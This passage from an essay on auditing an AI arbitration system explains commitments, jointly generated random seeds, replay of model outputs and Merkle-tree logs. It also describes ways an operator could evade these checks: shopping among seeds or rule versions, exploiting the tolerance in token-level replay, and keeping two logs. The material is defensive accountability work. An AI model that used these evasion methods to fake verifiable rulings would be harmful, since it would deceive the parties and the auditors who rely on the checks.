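Hiding requires a stronger assumption, because a function could copy the first few letters of the file into its output even if finding two inputs with the same output were infeasible. The standard argument therefore models *H* as a function whose outputs are chosen at random. Cryptographers accept this assumption for well-studied hash functions, but they haven't proved it.

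No scheme can be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding, so every scheme depends on some limit to someone's computing power. Suppose that a scheme is perfectly hiding, and that the operator has published *c* as a commitment to *m*. Then *c* must be exactly as likely to come from any other file *m′*, or else a reader with unlimited computing power could use the difference to improve her guess. So some number *r′* must satisfy Com(*m′*, *r′*) = *c*. An operator with unlimited computing power could find *r′* and open *c* to *m′*, so the scheme isn't perfectly binding. Conversely, if *c* can be opened to only one file, a reader with unlimited computing power could find that file by trying every file with every random number, so the scheme isn't perfectly hiding.

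The hash construction is neither perfectly binding nor perfectly hiding. There are far more possible pairs of *r* and *m* than there are 256-bit outputs, so some pairs must share an output, even if nobody can find them. If *H* behaves like a random function, there is also about a 37 percent (1/*e*) chance that no value of *r* makes a given wrong guess at *m* match *c*, and a reader with unlimited computing power could rule out such a guess. Neither flaw matters in practice today, but both affect how long a commitment lasts.

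### Committing to the rule in the homeowner's case

Suppose the operator prepares a new version of its arbiter in February and fixes it on 1 March. The operator makes a separate commitment to each part of the decision rule, each with its own random number, so that it can later reveal the instructions without revealing the weights.

| Part of the rule | What the operator commits to | Who sees it, and when |
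|---|---|---|
| Norms | The contract terms and legal rules that the model must apply | Everyone, immediately |
| Instructions | The exact text placed before the parties' documents | A reviewer if someone challenges a ruling; everyone once the version retires |
| Weights | The complete file | An auditor, under a promise of confidentiality |
| Software and settings | Program versions and the settings for sampling words | A reviewer if someone challenges a ruling |
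| Reference documents | A snapshot of the collection that the software searches | A reviewer if someone challenges a ruling |

Each commitment is 64 characters long, so all five fit in a small newspaper advertisement. Kroll and colleagues suggest publishing commitments in a newspaper or in the *Federal Register*, the US government's daily journal. Both have a reliable date, and every reader gets the same text. On its own website, the operator could edit the page later or show different strings to different visitors.

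The homeowner's case reaches the operator on 10 June. The operator's notice to both sides includes the five strings, and so does the ruling in July. She can check them against the newspaper in a few minutes without any technical skill. If they match, she knows that the operator has named a rule it fixed more than three months before her case arrived. She can also compare strings with a neighbour whose case the arbiter decided in May. This comparison works only if the operator makes one commitment for each version of the rule. If it drew a new *r* for every case, the strings would differ even when the files were identical.

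Even so, 1 March may have been too late. If the homeowner stopped paying in January, the firm has known about the dispute since then and could have described it to the operator. Kroll and colleagues imagine a corrupt tax authority that picks its victims, guesses what they will put in their returns, and writes its audit rule to fit. To prevent this, they want operators to publish commitments far in advance. The American Arbitration Association applies the version of its published rules in force when a case is filed. Doing the same with an arbiter's instructions would leave the same gap. A safer date would be the day the homeowner signed the building contract, before any dispute existed. But the arbiter might then have to decide her case with a model that is two years old and worse at reading photographs, and the operator would have to keep every old version in working order. The date of her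 first complaint might be a reasonable compromise.

In August she challenges the ruling because it relied on the firm's invoice and barely mentioned her photographs. The reviewer asks the operator for the two things needed to open the commitment, the instructions *m* and the random number *r*, then computes *H*(*r*, *m*) and compares the result with the value printed in the newspaper. If they match, the reviewer has the exact text that the operator fixed on 1 March and can check whether it contains the invoice rule. The reviewer still doesn't know whether the operator used this text in her case. Finding out takes either a rerun of the case or a zero-knowledge proof, which can show, without revealing the rule, that the committed rule produced the ruling.

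The reviewer also needs to look beyond her case. As Kroll and colleagues point out, people who check only their own decisions won't expose departures from the rule in their own favour. If the operator quietly gave the firm a better rule in another case, the firm is unlikely to complain.

### What a commitment does not stop

Kroll and colleagues use the board game Diplomacy as an example of a commitment made on paper. Each player writes down moves in secret, and a game master keeps them in an envelope until everyone has finished. The envelope stops players from changing their moves after they learn their rivals' moves, but it doesn't stop them from writing an impossible move, nonsense or nothing. An operator who commits to a rule in advance has much the same freedom over what the rule says.

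An operator can commit to an unfair rule, such as the invoice rule, as easily as to a fair one, so someone should examine the rule before it is used to decide any cases. An auditor could read the instructions in February, try the arbiter on test disputes, and publish an approval that quotes the commitments. Parties could then check that the version named in their ruling is the one the auditor approved. American elections show why this check is needed. Many jurisdictions require voting software to be certified before officials use it, but in many cases officials have used uncertified updates because they wanted a bug fix or a new function. An auditor will probably notice an invoice rule written in plain English, but finding a preference hidden in the weights is much harder and would take statistical tests on many pairs of cases.

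The operator may refuse to open its commitment, saying that it has lost the file or producing a random number that doesn't work. Everyone then knows that something is wrong, but not what. The operator may have committed to gibberish, or to something too embarrassing to show. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an oversight authority could punish the operator and assume the worst about the missing file. They compare this to a federal rule of civil procedure on electronic evidence. If a party fails to take reasonable steps to preserve such evidence, and intends to deprive the other side of it, the court may presume that the evidence was unfavourable to that party.

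This remedy fits a government agency better than an arbiter, because the agency is a party to the dispute and the operator isn't. If the operator hides its instructions and the reviewer therefore rules for the homeowner, the firm loses because of misconduct it may have had no part in. It would be fairer to cancel the ruling, refund the fee and send the case to another arbiter. But a refund of $2,500 won't deter an operator that earns $500,000 a year from the firm. The reviewer also couldn't tell an honest operator whose disk has failed from a dishonest one, since losing the 32 bytes of *r* makes a commitment useless.

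It is better to make refusal impossible. On 1 March, the operator could deposit the files and random numbers with an independent body, which would immediately check that they open every commitment. This would also guard against lost files and false commitments. The parties would have to trust that body to keep the files safe and not to side with the operator, but that seems a smaller demand than trusting the operator itself.

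**The operator makes many commitments and opens only one.** A tipster who seals a prediction for every horse in a race can always open an envelope with the winner's name in it. In the same way, the operator could write ten optional clauses, each favouring one side on some point, and commit separately to all 1,024 combinations (2¹⁰) on 1 March. When the homeowner's case arrives, the operator could open whichever combination suits the firm, and the opening would be valid and the date genuine.

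To prevent this, the operator should number its versions in order and have only one in force at a time. The notice to the parties should name the version, and the operator should send it before seeing any evidence. The operator should also have to reveal every version eventually, including those it never used, because it would then have to explain a large number of unused ones.

Some of these precautions would not prevent a form of the trick that looks more legitimate. If the operator issues a routine update every week and may take up to four weeks to register a new case, it can choose among four or five versions of the rules by timing the registration of the homeowner's case. The version used should therefore depend on a date the operator can't change, such as the date on the homeowner's own filing receipt.

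### When the cryptography weakens

Commitments may have to last for years, because a party may challenge an old ruling and an operator may want old instructions to stay secret. Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026 that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. According to the companies, they pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US post-quantum standards, newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

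The statement names no algorithms. Three days earlier, the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency) and two other government offices had said only that the discoveries affect "some cryptography currently in use". In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complained that the government won't say which cryptography is affected, and that experts who could explain are keeping quiet. NIST (2026), which issues the standards for cryptography, said it remains confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to switch to them faster. Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) identified the two schemes its researchers had attacked (a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and a reduced version of the cipher AES) and said the results did not affect any systems in use.

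An operator can't tell from the December statement whether its commitments are at risk, but it can work out what it would lose if they were. The loss would depend on whether binding or hiding failed.

If binding failed, the operator could open an old commitment to a new file. A hash function has failed if someone can create two files with the same hash or, much worse, find a second file that matches an existing hash. In 2004, researchers showed how to do the first with MD5, a hash function then in wide use. For at least two decades afterwards, nobody published a practical way to do the second. An operator that wanted to cheat on a commitment from years ago would need to do the second, unless it already knew about the weakness when it made the commitment. In that case, it could have prepared two files with the same hash and chosen later which one to reveal. So commitments made before the public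 learns of a weakness aren't automatically safe. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, and someone else may have made the same ones earlier.

If hiding failed, the operator couldn't withdraw its commitments, because copies would be in newspaper archives. The damage would be limited, because a 256-bit string can't contain more than 256 bits of information, so nobody could reconstruct a file of weights from it. A reader might still tell which of a few likely texts the operator had used as its instructions. The operator can guard against this by making *r* longer, say 512 bits. As long as *H* spreads its outputs evenly, almost every possible file then matches *c* for an enormous number of values of *r*, so even unlimited computing power would hardly help the reader tell which text was used.

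An operator can also renew a commitment before the old hash function fails. Let *c*₁ = *H*₁(*r*₁, *m*) be the old commitment and *H*₂ a newer hash function. The operator draws a new random number *r*₂ and publishes

*c*₂ = *H*₂(*r*₂, (*m*, *r*₁, *c*₁))

Anyone who later opens the new commitment checks the file against both *c*₂ and *c*₁. When the operator published *c*₂, it could not yet open *c*₁ to a different file, so a file that passes both checks must be the original. The new commitment has to contain *m* itself. If the operator sealed only the old string *c*₁, it would prove that the string existed on that date, but the link between the string and the file would still depend on *H*₁. An outsider therefore can't renew a commitment to a secret rule, because they don't have *m*. The operator or the body that holds its files must do it, and a contract should require them to, because an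 operator with something to hide might be happy to let its old commitments weaken.

The operator could also commit to the file twice from the beginning, using two hash functions of different design and a separate random number for each. This would strengthen binding, since the operator would have to break both functions to change the file undetected. It would also weaken hiding, since a reader could learn about the file by breaking either one.

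Proof of a commitment's date and authorship can fail too. If the operator publishes its commitments online with a digital signature and the signature scheme breaks, a forger could issue commitments in its name, and the operator could disown a real one by blaming a forger. A commitment printed in a newspaper and kept in a library doesn't depend on any signature scheme. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that organisations are ready if they can change algorithms quickly, whichever one they trust today. The same applies to commitments that depend on cryptography, so the operator needs to record which hash function it used for each one and keep every file and random number for as long as someone could still challenge a ruling.

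## Random choices and repeatable rulings

An operator could commit to its whole decision rule in March, open every commitment on request, and still choose who wins the homeowner's case. The rule leaves part of the result to chance, and the commitment doesn't cover the random numbers the software draws when it runs.

The operator can therefore rerun the case until the firm wins. If the firm wins each run with probability *p*, at least one of *k* runs goes its way with probability

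1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If the firm would win 30 percent of honest runs on the homeowner's file, its chance of winning at least once in ten runs is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 percent. Even a claim that would win only one honest run in twenty has a 95 percent chance of winning at least once if the operator runs it 59 times. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, put the price of a language model's output at a few dollars per million tokens (words or pieces of words). A ruling of 2,000 tokens therefore costs about a cent to write, while the operator earns $2,500 for the case.

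Repeating the run wouldn't expose this if the operator chose the seed. Anyone who runs the committed rule on the homeowner's file with the recorded seed will get the ruling she received, but won't learn about the nine seeds the operator threw away.

### A seed that nobody can choose

Kroll and colleagues recommend that designers generate all of a program's random choices from a single recorded seed. The operator then has only one random number to tamper with, so the parties need a way to produce that number without trusting the operator or each other.

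In 1981, the computer scientist Manuel Blum showed how two people who distrust each other can toss a coin by telephone. With commitments, the method works like this:

1. The homeowner secretly picks 0 or 1 and sends the firm a commitment to her choice.
2. The firm announces its own 0 or 1.
3. The homeowner opens her commitment, and the firm checks it.
4. If the two numbers are equal, the homeowner wins. Otherwise the firm wins.

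The commitment hides her number, so the firm can't match its own to it. The commitment also binds her, so she can't change her number after hearing the firm's. If either of them chooses at random, each wins with probability one half, whatever the other does.

The homeowner knows the result as soon as the firm speaks, but the firm has to wait for her to open the commitment. If she has lost, she can hang up and blame the line. If they then start again, her chance of winning rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and it keeps rising with each further restart. For a coin toss, they can agree that whoever hangs up loses. That doesn't work for an operator, which isn't a party and has no case to lose. Leaving a missing number out of the seed doesn't work either, because a participant can then choose between two seeds by revealing or withholding its number. In the case where the firm has a 30 percent chance, having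 two draws raises it to 51 percent.

It is safer if nobody has anything left to withhold by the time the result can be known. The following procedure adapts one by Kroll and colleagues, and uses the independent body that already holds the operator's committed files:

1. On 1 March, the operator commits to a list of secret random numbers, one for each future case, and deposits the list with the independent body.
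2. The operator numbers cases in the order of their filing receipts. The homeowner's is number 412.
3. Each party picks a random number, deposits it with the same body, and sends the other side a commitment to it. Forty rolls of an ordinary die are enough, since they have about 10³¹ possible results.
4. The file closes, and the operator sends both parties a hash of everything in it.
5. At an hour that the rules fixed in advance, a public source of randomness publishes a number.
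6. The independent body reveals the three secret numbers. Anyone can check them against the commitments and compute the seed.
7. The operator runs the case with that seed and issues the ruling.

In symbols, the seed is

*s* = *H*(*u*, *h*, *f*, *b*, *n*, *H*(*x*))

where *u*, *h* and *f* are the secret numbers of the operator, the homeowner and the firm, *b* is the public number, *n* is the case number and *x* is the file.

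One honest contributor is enough to make the seed random. Suppose each number is a single digit and the seed is the last digit of their sum. If the operator's digit is 7, the firm's is 9 and the public source's is 5, they add up to 21, and each of the homeowner's ten possible digits gives a different seed. So if she chose hers at random, and the others chose theirs without knowing it, every seed is equally likely. A good hash function has much the same effect on long numbers.

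The file must close before anyone knows the seed, because a small change to the file works like a new seed. If the firm knew *s*, it could try its statement with and without a comma and submit the version that won. The case numbers matter for a similar reason. Kroll and colleagues warn that an operator with a prepared series of random values can "shop" among them by changing the order in which it takes cases.

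Public sources of randomness can be rigged, accidentally biased, or distrusted. Kroll and colleagues point out that someone can weight a die, or chill some of the balls in a lottery machine and pick out the cold ones. An employee of an association that runs American state lotteries installed software on the computer that made the draws, used it to buy winning tickets, and received a ten-year sentence. The 1969 draft lottery drew birthdays from some months more often than from others, although nobody had tampered with it. NIST publishes new random numbers every few minutes, but some people distrust them because of the agency's history with the NSA. In the procedure above, an operator that controlled the public source would still have to learn the homeowner's secret number from the independent body before it could steer the seed.

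### A lottery that did not draw at random

The United States gives out 50,000 visas a year by lottery to people from countries that send it few immigrants. For the 2012 Diversity Visa Lottery, almost 15 million petitions arrived in 30 days, and the State Department's computer was supposed to put those from each region into random order. The department posted the results on 1 May 2011. People soon complained that nearly all the winners had applied in the first two days, and on 5 May the department closed the website.

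In *Smirnov v. Clinton* (2012), a suit by some of the winners, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained what had happened. The department had used a new program to randomise the petitions, but "it didn't randomize". The program took them in the order the computer had stored them, so 98 percent of the winners had applied on the first two days. The others won because the database had placed some later petitions in gaps on its hard drives.

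According to the State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011), the department had dropped a commercial statistics program that had worked for years and asked a contractor to write a replacement. The contractor tested whether the new program picked the right number of people in total and from each region, but not whether it picked them at random. Running the program twice on the same petitions would have exposed the fault, because it would have chosen the same people both times.

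The error came to light because it was enormous. If the program had favoured early applicants only slightly, no applicant could have noticed. An outsider could not have checked a draw by repeating it either, because the lottery software appears to take its random numbers from the computer's operating system and keep no seed. Kroll and colleagues add that this uncertainty can endanger the winners. Some people suspect the United States of favouring its friends, so a winner may face reprisals at home as a supposed collaborator. Kroll and colleagues propose that the department commit to its software and the applications, and draw with a seed that combines a random number from a public ceremony, a hash of each application, and a number that the department chooses and publishes before anyone applies. It would still be hard to prove that the department had not added invented applicants.

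The department cancelled the results and drew again in July. About 22,000 people had already seen that they had won, and most of those who sued lost in the second draw. The D.C. Circuit upheld the decision because the first draw had broken the regulations, and because restoring its results would have been at least as unfair to the second set of winners. That seems right for a lottery, where only the draw makes the result fair. But an operator that may cancel a draw after seeing the result can also rerun it until it gets the result it wants. An arbiter's operator rarely needs this power. If the software crashes halfway through the homeowner's ruling, the operator can run it again with the same seed.

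### Seeds that nobody explained

Elliptic curves are equations that computers use to sign messages and prove their identity online. NIST adopted a set of them as a standard in 2000, and one, called P-256, now helps secure much of the web. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the standard gave a seed for each curve, and a hash function turns that seed into one of the numbers in the equation. The NSA had supplied the seeds and never said where they came from.

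The hash made it infeasible for the NSA to choose a curve first and then find a seed for it. But the agency could have tried a vast number of seeds and kept one whose curve had a weakness only it knew about, much as an operator can rerun a case. People had reason to worry because the NSA had put a back door into another standard, a random number generator (Cook, 2026, *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*). In 2019, a researcher asked NIST for its records on the seeds, and NIST replied that it had none (MuckRock, *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*). The best available explanation was that an NSA employee had hashed a joke about giving himself a raise and later forgotten the wording.

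In October 2026, an Anthropic team used its model Claude to find the real origin of the NIST elliptic curve seeds. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) describes the method, which Valsorda confirmed by writing his own version. Someone had started an ordinary random number generator from the computer's clock and tried its outputs in order until one gave a usable curve. P-256 came from the 1,842nd output of a run that began on 16 August 1997 at 01:52:34 UTC.

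This limits how much choice the NSA could have had. Valsorda generously supposes that the agency was free to use any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable curves. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so the agency would have had about a billion (2³⁰) options, far fewer than the 2⁷⁰ seeds needed for the attack that some cryptographers had imagined. About half the seeds that pass the known tests never appeared in the standard, and nobody has found out why, but the factor of 16 allows for this. The standard's makers described the curves as generated "verifiably at random", as Valsorda noted in an earlier post, but for 26 years people could verify only the step from the seed to the curve.

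An arbiter's seed has to meet a stricter standard than this. A billion choices were too few to find an extremely rare weak curve, but an operator needs only a seed that makes the firm win, and three in ten seeds do. If the operator took seeds from the clock, it could wait a few seconds for one that favors the firm, and the choice would still look innocent.

### Why the same seed can give a different ruling

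Even a fair seed is of little use if the same rule, file and seed can produce different rulings, as they often do on ordinary equipment.

Even if the operator removes the effect of the random draws, a model's output can still vary between runs. Language models have a setting called temperature, which controls how much the random draws matter. At temperature zero, the software always writes the most probable next word, so the seed has no effect. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab that Karvonen and colleagues cite, 1,000 runs of one large model on the same input at temperature zero still produced 80 different texts.

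Much of the variation comes from rounding. Computers store these numbers to a limited precision and round after each step, so the order of additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds the 4s to 1,000 one at a time, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 each time and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two 4s together first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

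The graphics processors (GPUs) that run language models split such sums among many small units. The split can depend on the type of chip, the software, and how many customers' requests the machine is handling in one batch. Different splits can give slightly different results, and when two words are almost equally probable, that can change which one ranks first. The model then continues from a different word, and the rest of the text may change too. In some models, the requests in a batch also compete for the same parts of the model. The wording of the homeowner's ruling may therefore depend on how busy the service was at that moment.

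Even an honest operator may therefore be unable to reproduce its own ruling. A dishonest operator can blame rounding for any mismatch, and can also rerun the case with the agreed seed and choose among the rulings that rounding differences produce.

### Exact replay and replay with a tolerance

One remedy is to remove the variation. In *EigenAI*, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) describe a commercial system that their company, Eigen Labs, built for this purpose. The system's listed uses include dispute resolution. It fixes the GPU type and the version of every piece of software, and its own routines always add numbers in the same order. Thinking Machines Lab took a similar approach with "batch-invariant" routines, which give the same result however many requests share the machine.

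Alves and colleagues ran 1,000 prompts repeatedly on two machines with the same type of GPU, an H100. They hashed the prompt, the generated text and the model's internal scores each time, and every hash matched across 10,000 runs. Changing the batch size by 20 percent or giving the machines other work made no difference. The system took about 1.8 percent longer to produce text. During testing, faulty memory chips caused some mismatches, which the team fixed by turning on error correction.

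When the vendor compared an H100 with an older A100, none of the hashes matched. The internal scores differed by only about one part in ten million, so the words may often have been the same, but a checker who compares hashes would see only a failure. The vendor was testing its own product, though anyone with both kinds of machine and the software could repeat the tests.

Karvonen and colleagues accept small differences and use a method called Token-DiFR to try to tell them apart from cheating. The checker gives the case file and the finished ruling to a trusted copy of the model, which computes the word it would have written next at each position. Because the copy works from the words already in the ruling instead of writing a new one, an unusual word near the beginning doesn't throw off the rest of the comparison.

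The method relies on a common way of sampling. For each possible word *i*, the software takes the model's score ℓᵢ, adds a random amount *g*ᵢ that the seed determines, and writes the word with the highest total

*z*ᵢ = ℓᵢ + *T* · *g*ᵢ

where *T* is the temperature. If the checker's copy would have written word *v* and the ruling contains word *w*, the gap is

*δ* = *z*ᵥ − *z*_w

The gap is zero if the words are the same, and small if they were nearly tied. The checker averages the gap over many words and compares the result with the average from honest machines.

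Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models, using about a million tokens for each configuration. Honest runs on various machines matched the checker's choice for 95 to 100 percent of tokens, while runs with the wrong seed matched it for 76 to 85 percent. The wrong-seed runs matched so often because most tokens in a text are almost certain to be chosen whatever the seed.

The researchers scored how well the method separated honest from faulty runs, with 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. On the hardest of the three models, with honest runs from several kinds of machine, the score for a wrong seed was 0.9999 after only 100 tokens. For a model with heavily compressed weights, it was 0.9993 after 300. But when the temperature was raised from 1.0 to 1.1, the score reached only 0.77 after 10,000 tokens, and the method did no better than guessing if false alarms were limited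 to 1 percent of honest samples. When the checker used the same equipment as the operator, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even this change.

| | Exact replay (Alves and colleagues) | Replay with a tolerance (Karvonen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| What the operator must do | Fix the software and the type of GPU | Share the seed and the sampling method |
| Extra cost of a ruling | About 1.8 percent more time | None |
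| Work for the checker | Run the case again and compare hashes | Pass the finished text through the model once |
| Honest runs | All match on the same type of GPU, none on a different type | 95 to 100 percent of tokens match |
| Wrong seed | Shows up as a different hash | Shows up after about 100 tokens |
| Slightly higher temperature | Shows up as a different hash | Hard to detect on mixed equipment |

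A ruling of 2,000 tokens is long enough for the tolerant method to detect a wrong seed. For subtler changes, Karvonen and colleagues recommend samples of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, which means pooling several rulings. A good result then shows that the operator's rulings look honest as a group, but it doesn't establish that the homeowner's own ruling was honest.

The tolerance could also let a careful operator cheat. If 1 or 2 percent of tokens can differ in an honest run, her ruling has 20 to 40 places where either of two words would pass, and the operator could try different combinations until the argument favoured the firm. Karvonen and colleagues tested a somewhat similar fault, which picked at random between the two most probable words at one position in a hundred. Their standard score did not detect it on the hardest model. A score that concentrated on the largest gaps did detect it, but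 needed 10,000 tokens, and an operator that used only near-ties would leave no large gaps to find. So exact replay looks better for a ruling that someone has challenged, while the tolerant method suits routine checks across many cases and machines.

### A repeatable text and a repeatable verdict

The homeowner cares much less about the wording of her ruling than about the verdict, meaning who wins and how much they get. Two rulings can both award her the $10,000 while sharing hardly a sentence. But an arbiter with a fixed seed could produce identical text on every run, even in a case where a different seed would have made the other side win.

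The operator can measure how much the verdict depends on chance by running the case with many seeds. If the homeowner wins 97 runs out of 100, the seed hardly mattered. If she wins 55, the verdict depended almost entirely on the seed, and replaying her one ruling exactly would never reveal this.

The operator could go further and make repeated runs part of the procedure. It could derive 101 seeds by hashing the agreed one together with the numbers 1 to 101, run the case with each, and issue the verdict that most runs support. A firm that would win 30 percent of single runs would then have less than a 1 in 50,000 chance of winning. Repeating the whole procedure ten times would barely help it, so the operator would gain almost nothing by cheating with seeds except in close cases. At a few dollars per million tokens, 101 runs on a file of 10,000 tokens would cost perhaps ten dollars. The operator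 could also tell the parties how the runs divided, since a homeowner who lost by 54 to 47 would have good reason to ask for a human review.

Agreement between runs doesn't make a verdict correct, though. If the hidden instructions contain the invoice rule, all 101 runs may favour the firm, and anyone who repeats them will get the same result. The faulty visa program would also have picked the same winners every time it ran on the same stored petitions, so a checker who only compared runs would have approved it.

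### Who can rerun the case

Either kind of replay requires the model's weights, the instructions, the file and the seed. The homeowner has her own file and can learn the seed, but she depends on the operator for access to the weights and instructions.

If the weights are public, a party to a case can hire an expert to rerun it, and the expert needs only the instructions and settings from the operator. *Constrained Policy Optimization for Provably Fair Order Matching* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on matching buyers with sellers in financial markets, contrasts this open replay with replay by a committee whose members each hold part of a key. Open replay gives up the model's secrecy, while replay by committee requires everyone else to trust the members.

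EigenAI uses a committee to protect the parties' documents. The operator encrypts and publishes each request and result. If someone challenges a result, committee members rerun the request inside sealed areas of their chips. A sealed area receives the decryption key only after the chip attests that the area is running the approved software. The members then vote on whether the outputs match. The design assumes that honest members hold at least two thirds of the money the committee has staked. A homeowner might accept this more readily than the operator's word, but she would be relying on people she has never met and on a chip maker.

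If the operator rents its model from a developer that keeps the weights secret, neither the homeowner nor the operator can replay the case. The developer can check its own output, and has reason to, because faults can also be accidental. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that kept the service from choosing the most probable words and went unnoticed for weeks. But if the developer checks itself, the parties have to trust the developer too. For an independent check, they would need an auditor with access to the weights, or a zero-knowledge proof that the secret model produced the ruling.

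A rented public model is easier to check, though the company hosting it may not run it as published. Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts at temperature zero to each of five companies offering the same public model. Two were running something close to the advertised version. The other three differed more, and two of those were using older standing instructions, which probably explains much of the difference. This suggests that replay can reveal changed instructions as well as changed weights, at least with half a million tokens from each company. But a dishonest host could run the advertised model at temperature zero, where outsiders can easily test it, and a cheaper one for everything else. To check real rulings made at higher temperatures, the checker needs their actual seeds.

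All of this must remain possible as long as a party may challenge a ruling. Exact replay requires keeping the old software and at least one working GPU of the original type, because an honest run on a newer GPU may produce a different hash.

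## Records that cannot be changed unnoticed

Anyone who reruns the homeowner's case has to start from the operator's records, which list the version of the rule, the model's input files, and the seed. If the operator has altered these records, even an exact rerun will reproduce a ruling on the wrong file.

### What the record has to contain

| Entry | What the operator stores | Who gets to see it |
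|---|---|---|
| Rule version | The version number and its published commitments | Everyone |
| Evidence as received | Every file as it arrived, and the copy that went to the model | The parties and a reviewer |
| Retrieved material | Every passage that the software looked up and added to the input | The parties and a reviewer |
| Seed | The seed and the secret numbers behind it | Everyone, once the file has closed |
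| Full output | All the text the model wrote, including summaries and drafts | A reviewer, and the parties except where it quotes secret instructions |
| Human edits | The draft, each later version, and who changed it | A reviewer, and perhaps the parties |
| Times | When each of these events happened | The parties and a reviewer |

The operator should store the evidence exactly as it arrived. Software often shrinks photographs before passing them to a model, and a stain that is obvious at full size may disappear in the smaller copy. If the record holds only that copy, a reviewer will think the homeowner sent a useless picture. Summaries lose detail too, so *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires a sealed record to contain the full account of a decision.

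Deciding who should see the human edits is harder. Arbitrators usually deliberate in private, and they may cross out less if they expect the losing side to read every deleted sentence. But without the draft, nobody can tell whether the arbitrator reviewed it thoroughly or just signed it. The operator could store every version, tell the parties only how much of the text the human changed, and let a reviewer read the stored versions if someone challenges the ruling.

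The log doesn't need to contain any of this in readable form. The operator can keep the documents privately and put only a commitment to each one in the log. The operator can then show one document to one person without exposing the others. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), an audit system for AI agents, similarly encrypts its entries and lets the system's user disclose them one at a time.

An arbiter's operator can also delete old documents. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that controls what AI agents may do. The system erases the contents of old entries but keeps their hashes, and it logs the erasure too. Anyone can still check the remaining hashes, but nobody can rerun a case once its evidence is erased, so the operator shouldn't erase anything while a party can still challenge the ruling.

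### Hash chains

In a hash chain, the hash of each entry depends on the hash of the one before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *i*, *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the hash of the contents of entry *i*. Suppose entry 5,310 records that the homeowner's photographs arrived on 24 June, a day before the deadline, and the operator changes the date to 26 June. The entry's hash changes, so entry 5,311 no longer matches it, and a program that recomputes the chain will report the break. If the operator deletes the entry instead, the numbers jump from 5,309 to 5,311.

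The operator can also recompute every later hash, which takes a computer seconds and leaves no breaks in the chain. Only a hash stored outside the operator's reach can reveal the rewrite, as *aiAuthZ* acknowledges. If the homeowner wrote down the latest hash on 30 June, the rewritten chain won't contain it.

A long chain takes a lot of data to check, though. To connect her entry to a hash that the operator published a million entries later, the homeowner would need *e*ᵢ for every entry in between, or about 32 megabytes of hashes.

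### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree does the same job with far less data. The operator hashes the records of its rulings, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until it has a single hash, called the root. With four rulings, the tree looks like this:

```
               R = H(p, q)
              /           \
      p = H(a, b)       q = H(c, d)
       /     \           /     \
      a       b         c       d
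      |       |         |       |
     411     412       413     414
```

The letters *a* to *d* are the hashes of the records in cases 411 to 414, and *R* is the root, which the operator publishes. The homeowner's case is number 412. To check that her record is in the log, she does the following:

1. She hashes her own copy of the record, which gives *b*.
2. The operator sends her *a* and *q*.
3. She computes *p* = *H*(*a*, *b*), and then *H*(*p*, *q*).
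4. She compares the result with the published *R*.

If the operator has changed anything in its record of her case, her *b* will differ from the one in the tree, and her root will not match the tree's root. To deceive her, the operator would have to find two different inputs with the same hash. She learns nothing about the other three cases, because *a* and *q* are only hashes.

Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* requires the hash input to start with one fixed byte for a record and a different one for a pair of hashes. Otherwise, someone could pass off a pair of hashes as a record.

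Each extra level doubles the number of rulings the tree can hold, so 20 levels are enough for a million (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). The homeowner would then need 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. For a billion rulings, she would need 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

### Proving that the log has only grown

Suppose the operator adds cases 415 and 416, whose records have the hashes *e* and *f*. It computes *r* = *H*(*e*, *f*) and publishes a new root, *R′* = *H*(*R*, *r*). Someone who kept the old root *R* can ask for *r*, compute *H*(*R*, *r*) and compare the result with *R′*. If they match, the new tree contains the whole old tree, so the operator can't have edited or deleted any old rulings or inserted a back-dated one among them. The proof takes more hashes if the old log's size wasn't a power of two, but with a million rulings it never takes more than 21.

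This doesn't stop the operator from keeping two logs. It could show the homeowner one in which her photographs arrived late, and show an auditor another in which they arrived on time and the model considered them. Each log would pass every test. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their design, and conclude that users must treat each log as a trusted third party unless another mechanism exposes the different versions.

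Outside witnesses can provide that mechanism. A witness remembers the last root it signed, and signs the next one only after checking the proof that the new log only adds to the old one. Suppose the homeowner accepts a root only if four of five witnesses have signed it. Two conflicting logs of the same size would then need eight signatures between them, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both. A consumer association, a builders' federation and a university could serve as witnesses, and the operator couldn't refuse them on privacy grounds because they would see only hashes. Printing the root in a newspaper every week would have much the same effect, except that the operator could still show different people different versions of the entries added since the last issue.

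### Certificate Transparency

The web has relied on logs of this kind since 2013. When a browser connects to a bank's site, the site presents a certificate in which a company called a certification authority vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to the site's address. Many authorities can vouch for any address, so a careless or corrupt one can help a criminal impersonate the bank.

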